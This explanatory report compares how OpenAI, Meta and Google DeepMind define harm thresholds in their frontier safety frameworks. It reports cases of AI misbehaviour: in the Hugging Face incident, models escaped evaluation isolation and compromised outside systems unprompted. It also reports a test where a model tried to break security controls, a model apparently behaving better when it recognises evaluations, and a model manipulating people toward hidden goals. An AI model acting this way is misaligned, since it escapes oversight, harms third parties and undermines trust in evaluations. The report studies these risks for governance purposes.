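# Risks of reusing one harm criterion across domains in AI safety frameworks

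## What a harm criterion is and how reusing one can go wrong

AI developers, legislators and the makers of safety tests have to decide which risks from an AI system count and when a developer must add safeguards. A harm criterion is the property they use to decide, such as how much a model helps an attacker, how many deaths could result, or how easily people mistake a generated video for a real one. Rule-makers often develop a criterion for one kind of harm and then apply it to others. This can go wrong because a biological attack, a wave of fraud and a slow loss of trust in public institutions come about in different ways, so a criterion that works for one may not measure the danger of another well.

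### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies set out most of their criteria in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the risks it finds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's index of the same documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had yet to publish one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework.

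Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. The developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and which abilities it would need, then tests its models for those abilities. Microsoft, for example, rates a model as high-risk if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a technical education trying to make and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer guards its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft and adds measures against misuse before release. If these safeguards fall short, most of the frameworks commit the developer to hold back the release or halt development.

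A model's capabilities are only a proxy for the risk it poses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how capable they are and how well society has prepared. Developers still use capability thresholds because they can test for capabilities, while nobody can yet estimate risk reliably, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

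### Uplift, severity and realism

Uplift is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with the model than without it. The situation without the model is the counterfactual baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at that time made its first assessment of a model against a fixed baseline from 2023, whereas Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. A new model that only equals its rivals would show almost no uplift by Microsoft's method but might show a great deal by Anthropic's.

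Severity is the size of a harm if it happens, measured in deaths, injuries, money or another unit. The British government's National Risk Register, for instance, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Expected harm also accounts for how likely the event is, which severity leaves out. It is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success, usually calculated per year.

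Realism has two meanings. Output realism is how easily people mistake generated text, sound or images for authentic ones, and it matters for deepfakes. Test realism is how closely an evaluation resembles the conditions in which the harm would occur. For example, a model that breaks into a practice network has shown real skill, but that network may lack the defenders and unexpected conditions of a real company's network. A model can produce a realistic fake in an unrealistic test, so a rule that requires "realism" has to specify which kind.

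All these criteria are ways of assessing a harm pathway, the chain of actors, steps and conditions by which an AI system's output or action leads to harm. Developers usually call their descriptions of these pathways threat models.

### Unit, cut-off and test

A company that applies "the same criterion" to biology and cyber may be using the same unit of measurement, the same cut-off at which the rule takes effect, or the same test to supply the evidence. It can easily share one of these without the others. For example, it could count expected deaths per year in both domains but tolerate fewer in one than in the other, and gather its evidence from laboratory trials in biology and from simulated networks in cyber. It could also give models the same kind of written exam in both domains but set different pass marks.

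The strongest case for reuse is for a common unit of harm, such as expected deaths or dollar losses. Koessler and colleagues argue that if companies measure cyber and weapons risks in the same unit, they can set the same limit for both and divide their safety effort consistently. If companies use only capability thresholds, they may unknowingly accept far more risk in one domain than in another.

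Whether the cut-off should be the same is more contested, though perhaps less than it appears. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 166 participants, roughly 120 answered the questions on how many thresholds there should be. They tended to reject a single threshold for unacceptable risks (a mean of −0.67) and to favor different thresholds for different types of harm (1.22). But the survey's examples of different types were deaths and economic damage, and someone who wants separate limits for those can still think that a death from a cyberattack counts as much as a death from a pathogen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the companies' policies. Its criteria call for each company to state the most risk it will accept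 in every domain, but allow the figure to be the same in all of them. They also call for that figure to be separate from the key risk indicators, which are measurable signs, such as test scores, that a company uses to track a risk it cannot measure directly.

Tests are the hardest part of a harm criterion to reuse across domains. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, reported in a post also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that some participants at an expert meeting during the AI Action Summit warned against applying one standard to every domain. The evidence differs too much, since cybercrime is an established problem and harm from AI systems acting on their own is a newer one. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. Numerical estimates are feasible for cyber incidents because reporting systems already exist, but the outcomes of a loss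 of human control vary too widely for anyone to estimate their severity well, and damage to the information environment may be impossible to quantify.

### Four kinds of harm pathway

Some harms require several steps to all succeed. Suppose an attacker has to plan an attack, build a weapon and deliver it, with chances of success of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, each assuming the earlier steps succeed. The chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004, or one in 250. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 0.005, while one that doubled the chance of building the weapon to 0.2 would raise it to 0.008. Because no step's chance can exceed 1, help with planning can multiply the total by at most 1.25, help with building by at most 10, and help with delivery, the binding stage here, by at most 20.

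Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this reasoning to biological weapons. Even very large uplift in the stages that depend on information may barely change the total while the physical stages remain hard. They consider this reassurance temporary, since laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are already lowering the physical barriers. They also warn that a simple product can understate the danger when an attacker has several routes through one step. In the invented case, a model could nearly double the danger by pointing out a second, independent means of delivery as unreliable as the first. The chance that at least one works would be 0.0975, which would bring the total to 0.0078.

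Other harms are small individually but add up. Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts at fraud in a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The loss is 100,000 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $50 million. If the criminals then use a model that writes messages twice as fast as they do, but no more convincingly, they make 200,000 attempts. At the same success rate, the loss doubles to $100 million. An experimenter who compared success per attempt with and without the model would find no uplift. A cut-off for the severity of single incidents would also miss the increase unless it was set at $50,000 or less.

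In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of uplift: efficacy uplift, a rise in the chance that an attack succeeds; volume uplift, a rise in the number of attacks; and target uplift, the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims. Of the nine kinds of cyberattack they modelled, phishing and data breaches had the largest volume uplift. For data breaches, the AI systems of late 2025 brought no gain in efficacy, so a test of success per attempt would have missed the increase in attacks. The data are weak because most of the estimates come from a language model playing various security experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but the distinction between kinds of uplift doesn't depend on them.

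Small increases in risk can add up across models as well as across attacks. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for cases where no new model crosses a threshold, because each adds little to what is already available, but the total risk still grows. This is more likely when the baseline shifts to include whatever is currently on the market.

Fraud produces incidents that can be counted, but a slow change in beliefs or institutions may not. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, yet over many sessions the assistant may make it harder for the user to consider other views of the quarrel. This harm cannot be measured by assessing each reply separately and adding up the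 results, because each reply changes how the user interprets the next one and what the user asks for. A sample of acceptable outputs therefore cannot establish that sustained use is safe. Li and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, without evidence that it is common, and they note that studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness.

Such pathways can also end in severe harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event caused by a very powerful AI system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. The usual frameworks fit the decisive kind better. The Frontier Model Forum's list of features that make a risk suitable for a framework includes effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible once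 triggered, typically without adequate warning. The Forum also notes that many developers cover a broader range of risks in other policies. A harm that a framework leaves out may therefore still get attention elsewhere in the company, though without the framework's power to stop a release.

Faster AI progress is different because it does harm mainly through other pathways. If AI systems automate much of AI research, more capable models arrive sooner, and people have less time to prepare for what those models can do. In the invented examples, faster research could raise both the chance of building the weapon and the number of fraud attempts. Anterola and colleagues therefore try to estimate expected harm for cyberattacks but not for automated research, where they propose to watch the rate of AI progress instead.

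### Three errors

A criterion that does not fit the pathway can miss a danger, as when a test of success per attempt does not detect a doubling of fraud. It can also raise a false alarm. A company that tested only for help with planning might impose its strictest safeguards on a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.004 to 0.005. More generally, Koessler and colleagues say that companies have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict. But whether an alarm is false also depends on severity. If there were one attempt a year and a success killed a million people, the extra 0.001 would mean 1,000 more expected deaths a year, and few people would call the safeguards excessive.

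The remaining error is to compare numbers that only look comparable. For example, American aviation rules, as Koessler and colleagues report, allow a chance of at most one in a billion per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public becomes unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. The aviation number is 100,000 times smaller, but it covers an hour rather than a year. Over a year of continuous flight, or 8,760 hours, the aviation limit comes to about one in 114,000, which is roughly eleven times smaller than the nuclear limit. Even that comparison means little, because one limit concerns the loss of an aircraft, perhaps with hundreds of people on board, and the other the death of one person. Both industries at least state their units, so a reader can do the conversion, which isn't possible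 when two AI thresholds share only a phrase such as "severe harm" or "meaningful uplift".

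## OpenAI and Meta: one entry test for every risk

Before a company can set a capability threshold, it has to decide which risks belong in its framework at all. OpenAI and Meta each decide this with a single list of conditions. A risk has to meet all of them, whether it comes from pathogens, hacking or propaganda. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables severe harm.
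- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome using older tools, such as those of 2021. An outcome counts as different if its scale, its cost or the type of attacker differs.
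- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three areas of capability meet the test: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories and sets capability thresholds for each. It studies five other areas, including nuclear and radiological weapons, as Research Categories without setting thresholds.

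The five conditions date from version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, and still seem to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, but no new version appears to have come out by late November. At the end of September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has the same three categories as before.

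OpenAI drew its conditions partly from a framework that Meta published in February 2025. Its successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, has four conditions: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta does not list measurability, but it counts a risk as plausible only if it can define a scenario that testers could simulate, which has much the same effect. Meta sets no threshold in deaths or dollars for "catastrophic".

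The Frontier Model Forum's four features are similar: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. The Forum uses them more loosely, to explain why frameworks are especially valuable for some risks. It also mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

### How the conditions sort harm pathways

Plausibility here depends less on likelihood than on whether an analyst can trace the route to the harm. The Forum states that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. A biological attack passes easily because an analyst can name each step from planning to release. A slow loss of trust in institutions has many small, interacting causes, so it would be hard to isolate the model's part in it. Meta's requirement that testers be able to simulate the scenario is even harder for such a harm to meet, because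 a faithful simulation might have to cover years of use by millions of people.

Whether a risk is measurable depends on what a developer can test, not on how dangerous the risk is. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked risks to its Research Categories. It said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material are high. A company can reasonably exclude what it cannot test from a document built on test thresholds, but the resulting list of tracked risks is not a ranking of dangers. Requiring measurability also makes it harder to track harms that depend on how many people use a model and for how long, because a capability test before release can't observe either.

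The severity condition does not specify whether the harm must come from one event or can be the total from many. If each fraud costs its victim $50,000, as in the earlier example, a loss of $200 billion would take four million successful frauds. Fraud on that scale would qualify only if OpenAI adds up the losses. It seems to do so in cybersecurity, where one of its stated concerns is a rise in the volume of existing attacks. Meta is more explicit, naming large-scale fraud, extortion and scams as one of its three catastrophic cyber outcomes. But losses from scams build up gradually and banks can sometimes recover the money, so this outcome fits Meta's own last condition poorly.

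The requirement that a harm be net new excludes fewer harms than its name suggests, because whether an outcome is new depends largely on how it is described. Propaganda existed in 2021, but no one could hold a personal conversation with each of ten million voters at almost no cost. Since OpenAI's wording allows for scale and cost, a large enough rise in the number of attacks could count as net new even if each attack is of a familiar kind.

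The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes the most slow pathways. There is a good reason for it, since a company most needs the power to block a release when nobody could repair the damage afterwards, whereas a slow harm leaves time to respond. But that time only helps if someone notices the harm, and people may notice an accumulating one late. Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and leaves these to its other safety processes. It is not entirely strict, since its list of emerging risks includes a gradual loss of human oversight, in which people come to rely on AI systems until they can no longer check or override them.

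A slow harm can also pass OpenAI's version of the test if it is irremediable. AI self-improvement passes partly because OpenAI describes a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities as "potentially irremediable".

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, also covered persuasion, but version 2 dropped it. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", but it didn't specify which of the five conditions persuasion fails. Persuasion only partly fails the measurability condition, since experimenters can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts people's opinions, though not so easily whether those shifts add up to severe harm. Novelty is also a weak reason to exclude persuasion, given the allowance for scale and cost. The most likely candidates are severity and the last condition,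 because influence on opinion usually works slowly and other people can argue back.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named risks that meet all five conditions. This objection is stronger for persuasion because a preparedness framework is meant to watch for dangers before they arrive. If current models cannot persuade well enough to cause severe harm, that is a reason to set a high threshold rather than none.

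OpenAI says that other policies cover the risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits manipulating political views. OpenAI also bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. Its *Safety* page lists an October 2026 report on "false front" operations that the company had disrupted. These measures may suit influence operations better than a threshold would, because a campaign depends on accounts, audiences and coordination that no test before release can observe. However, they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

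OpenAI reintroduced manipulation in a weaker form in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk beside cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. The framework defines three tiers of model capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after deployment may work better than evaluation beforehand. The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement.

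Excluding persuasion looks less consistent beside AI self-improvement, which also causes harm mainly through other pathways. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because faster research could outpace its ability to find and reduce new risks. One could similarly argue that a very persuasive model might weaken a society's ability to respond to other dangers. The best defense of the distinction is probably that OpenAI can measure the time between model generations but has no comparable measure of the health of public debate.

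### High and Critical in biology and cyber

Once a risk passes the entry test, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for it. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. These general definitions are the same in every category, but the specific thresholds differ a good deal.

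| Threshold | Who acts | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | A novice with basic relevant technical training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Biology, Critical | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat; or, for the model alone, the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat | None stated |
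| Cyber, High | Nobody named | Automated attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
| Cyber, Critical | The model itself, with tools | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from a high-level goal | None stated |
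| Self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | As much help as a very capable mid-career research engineer for each of them | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Self-improvement, Critical | The model itself | Fully automated AI research, for example a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | The pace of progress in 2024 |

The High threshold for biology is a full uplift criterion because it specifies a person, a task and a baseline without the model. The cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model can do. OpenAI's Governance Framework repeats the High cyber threshold almost word for word. It adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations" but still gives no baseline year.

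This difference in wording suits the two pathways. A biological attack normally requires a person to handle materials, so the risk from a model depends on how much it adds to that person's abilities, which may be far more for a novice than for an expert. A cyberattack can take place entirely in software, so if a model can carry out the whole attack, measuring the model's own ability is more informative. But that measurement leaves out how many attackers would use the model and how much it would help defenders find and repair flaws.

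OpenAI also varies its safeguards by domain. At the High level, if OpenAI uses a model on a large scale internally, the cyber category requires protection against misalignment, which means the model acting against its developer's intentions. The biology category has no such requirement at that level, and the self-improvement category requires only stronger security.

However, the shared labels can mislead. OpenAI associates Critical capability in biology with millions of deaths. For cyber, it refers to "catastrophe" without giving a number, and its High threshold for self-improvement describes a model that is as useful as a good colleague. Two capabilities rated High may therefore differ in both the amount and the kind of harm expected.

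Meta's wording is even more uniform. It rates a model as high-risk in any domain if deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that the model is a material factor in the outcome. Until April 2026, the main standard was that the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that it is the essential controlling factor. The new standard should cover more models, but Meta also softened the measures for each risk level. The measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

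The evidence Meta uses to judge a "substantial contribution" varies by domain. For network intrusions and software flaws, testers first give the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model succeeds on fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats the model as high-risk until it has run harder and more realistic tests. For fraud, there is no fixed score. Experts look for the largest bottlenecks in existing scam operations and design a test for each one a model might remove. This is close to searching for the binding stage. For loss of control, one of the first checks is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a skilled human at least two hours.

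### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards so it could observe its models' full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

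Uplift is hard to apply to this case because no person was trying to do the harmful task. OpenAI would have learned little about the danger by testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol makes novices better hackers. The High cyber threshold can cover such a case because it doesn't specify an actor. The incident also fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a severity criterion applied to each incident separately would have excluded it, even though it revealed a pathway that could lead to much worse harm.

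OpenAI had foreseen the general problem. Its 2025 framework treats malicious users and misaligned models separately, and warns that a model able to act alone for long periods and bypass monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this. Better wording in the framework would not have helped much without monitoring in place.

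Meta had added loss of control to its framework three months earlier, and had to adapt its outcome-based method to fit. For weapons and cyberattacks, it starts from a catastrophic outcome and works back to the scenarios that could produce it. For loss of control, it starts from two possible failures instead. The company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or it can no longer monitor the model's behavior in operation. Meta explains that many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, and it assumes that catastrophe would follow at some point. The requirement that an outcome be catastrophic therefore does little to filter risks in this domain. That may well be the right choice, since a company cannot test for a disaster it cannot describe, but it can test whether its monitoring works.

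### Astra, the first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these in training, so it built a second set from 20 more recent ones. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. This evidence is about the model's own abilities, as the cyber threshold requires, and does not compare attackers with and without the model.

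If a model is rated Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it does not seem to have done so. In practice, OpenAI stopped only part of its work. It paused some training for two weeks, which it attributed to the Hugging Face incident, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Whether this complied with the rule depends on what counts as a Critical standard, which OpenAI decides itself.

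The safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with defenders to get access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also block ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

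The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organizations and then to paying users. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the company rated two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cyber and High in biology. In practice, OpenAI now releases models rated Critical under stricter safeguards.

OpenAI now distinguishes severe cyber harm caused by malicious users from severe cyber harm caused by the model's own unauthorized actions. Its results suggest that one capability threshold cannot rank models on both risks. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model given very hard tasks would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. (The release announcement,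 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol in what seems to be the same evaluation.) Astra is the more dangerous of the two in the hands of an attacker, but on this evidence it is less likely to attack anyone unprompted. It is uncertain how far the second finding holds outside the laboratory, because Mowshowitz describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

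## Google DeepMind: one phrase for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation

OpenAI and Meta each apply one entry test to every risk. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead repeats one phrase in its capability thresholds. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches a threshold for misuse if its abilities would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". These words appear in the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, each time with different conditions:

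- Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear): the model gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios.
- Cyber: the model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks. The threshold names no type of attacker.
- Manipulation: the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people.

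The conditions suit the ways harm occurs fairly well. Specifying the actor makes sense for weapons, as it does in OpenAI's High threshold for biology. In manipulation, the model can affect the victim directly through conversation, so its effect on people matters more than any skill it gives an attacker.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation.

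### What "severe scale" applies to

Google DeepMind measures added harm as the difference between expected harm with the model and expected harm without any generative AI.

However, like OpenAI's severity condition, the phrase doesn't specify whether "severe scale" refers to the harm from a single event or the total over a year. Suppose one attacker a year tries to release a pathogen that would kill a million people, and a model raises the chance of success from 0.004 to 0.004001. The event would be severe, but the model adds only one expected death a year. In the earlier fraud example, each loss is small, but the model adds $50 million in losses a year.

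The condition about high-impact attacks suggests that Google DeepMind has single events in mind for cyber. It can hardly mean single events for manipulation, because changing one person's mind is rarely a severe harm, and usually only the combined effect on many people could be. The framework also gives no figure for "severe" in deaths, dollars or any other unit, so the same phrase may set different cut-offs in the three domains.

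The baseline also changes once a model has reached a threshold. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, they could cause the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes, which the fixed baseline in the thresholds would not prevent.

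### One security level, three reasons

Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft of the model's weights at all three thresholds. It calls this Security Level 2+. It takes the second level of a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Its reasons for not recommending more differ by domain, and it recommends higher levels for AI research:

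| Threshold | Security level | Main reason against a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2+ | The actors who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Cyber | 2+ | Automated defense and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft |
| Manipulation | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| AI research, acceleration | 3 | The speed-up would come from whole systems and workflows, not from the weights alone |
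| AI research, automation | 4 | None, although the whole industry would have to adopt this level |

The three matching recommendations are probably best described as a uniform result with separate explanations. According to the framework's list of changes, version 3.1 raised all three misuse thresholds to 2+ together, for the single stated purpose of protecting against non-state actors and insiders. This suggests a single decision. Google DeepMind could still have tailored each recommendation and reached the same answer three times, because the scale has few steps. The higher levels for AI research show that it does vary its recommendation when it thinks the stakes are greater.

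The explanations still matter because each depends on a different assumption, and one could fail while the others hold. The explanation for weapons depends on the thief also being the eventual user, but a capable group could steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind says that a leak could be highly damaging. The one for cyberattacks depends on defenders automating their work quickly enough to keep up with whoever holds the stolen model. The one for manipulation depends on having time to respond, and there may not be enough shortly before an election. If one of these assumptions failed, Google DeepMind would have grounds to raise security in that domain alone.

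Google DeepMind keeps manipulation in its framework and treats the slowness of the harm as a reason for lighter security. For slow harms, this approach is more proportionate than OpenAI's entry test, which excludes most of them.

### Lower thresholds and AI research

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Weapons is the only misuse domain with one. A model reaches this level if the uplift it gives to the same kinds of actor creates a material risk of attacks that could do significant harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels for weapons separately.

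Cyber and manipulation have no tracked level, which is odd because medium-sized harms are probably more common there than in weapons. An attack that shuts down one hospital, or a scam that empties a few thousand savings accounts, could be significant without being severe. Google DeepMind says it may add tracked levels as its threat modeling develops. Until then, cyber and manipulation have only "alert thresholds", set slightly below the critical level to warn that a model may soon reach it.

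Google DeepMind leaves the phrase about expected harm out of its thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the dangers in this domain are too abstract, uncertain and novel for the company to estimate the resulting harm. These dangers include rapid progress that outpaces institutions, and dependence on AI systems that nobody has good reason to trust.

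This is a sensible way to handle a pathway whose last steps are unknown, but the warning from the acceleration threshold may come late, because a model reaches it only after it has been speeding up research. The automation threshold avoids this problem because it describes what a model can do.

The combined domain of AI research and misalignment also has a tracked level. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This threshold also doesn't mention expected harm. Data on manipulation are similarly lacking, and Google DeepMind describes the research as "nascent", but it still uses the same phrase for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

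### Three ways of testing for the same thing

The November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro report shows how Google DeepMind applied the phrase under version 3.0, which had the same wording for the three misuse thresholds.

For weapons, experts tried to extract useful information from the model and compared the results with what they could find on the web. The model mostly saved time, and its answers lacked the detail that an attacker with few resources would need. Google DeepMind based its overall judgment on these results, exam questions and outside tests.

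To estimate the costs of cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's researchers divided more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years into seven phases, such as reconnaissance and delivery. They asked one or two specialists per attack what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. They used these estimates to interpret Gemini 3 Pro's scores on hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, enough to reach the alert threshold, but none of 13 new ones that simulated complete attacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level.

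For manipulation, the company ran an experiment with 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position, while others read cards with common arguments. The researchers used odds ratios to compare how many people in each group changed their views, signed a petition or agreed to donate. For example, if 30% of the card readers and 40% of the chatbot users signed, the odds ratio would be (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 1.56. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but the difference from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind reported that the results were not near the alert threshold.

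The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is little help in judging whether a model meets the threshold, which is relative to a world without generative AI. Two equally persuasive models could both exceed it. The comparison with the cards is more relevant, but an odds ratio of 1.56 for signing a petition does not correspond to any particular amount of harm. It also can't be compared with a cut in the cost of a cyberattack or an expert's opinion of a model's chemistry answers. The company uses three measures, and only its own judgment connects each of them to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

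That judgment can change a model's rating. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons under the previous version of the framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3.0, even though it did better on a test of planning laboratory work. Google DeepMind says the new version is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It may well be, since a test of knowledge alone can raise false alarms. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than a company's estimate of how much harm would follow.

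### Manipulation in three domains

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's fuller studies of Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and asked each to make a decision about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read cards that favored one side. The rest talked with the model, which had a hidden goal. With half of these participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

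The model was most effective in finance, less effective in public policy and least effective in health. In one health comparison, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the baseline cards did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one domain poorly predict results in another. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, because the health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two countries.

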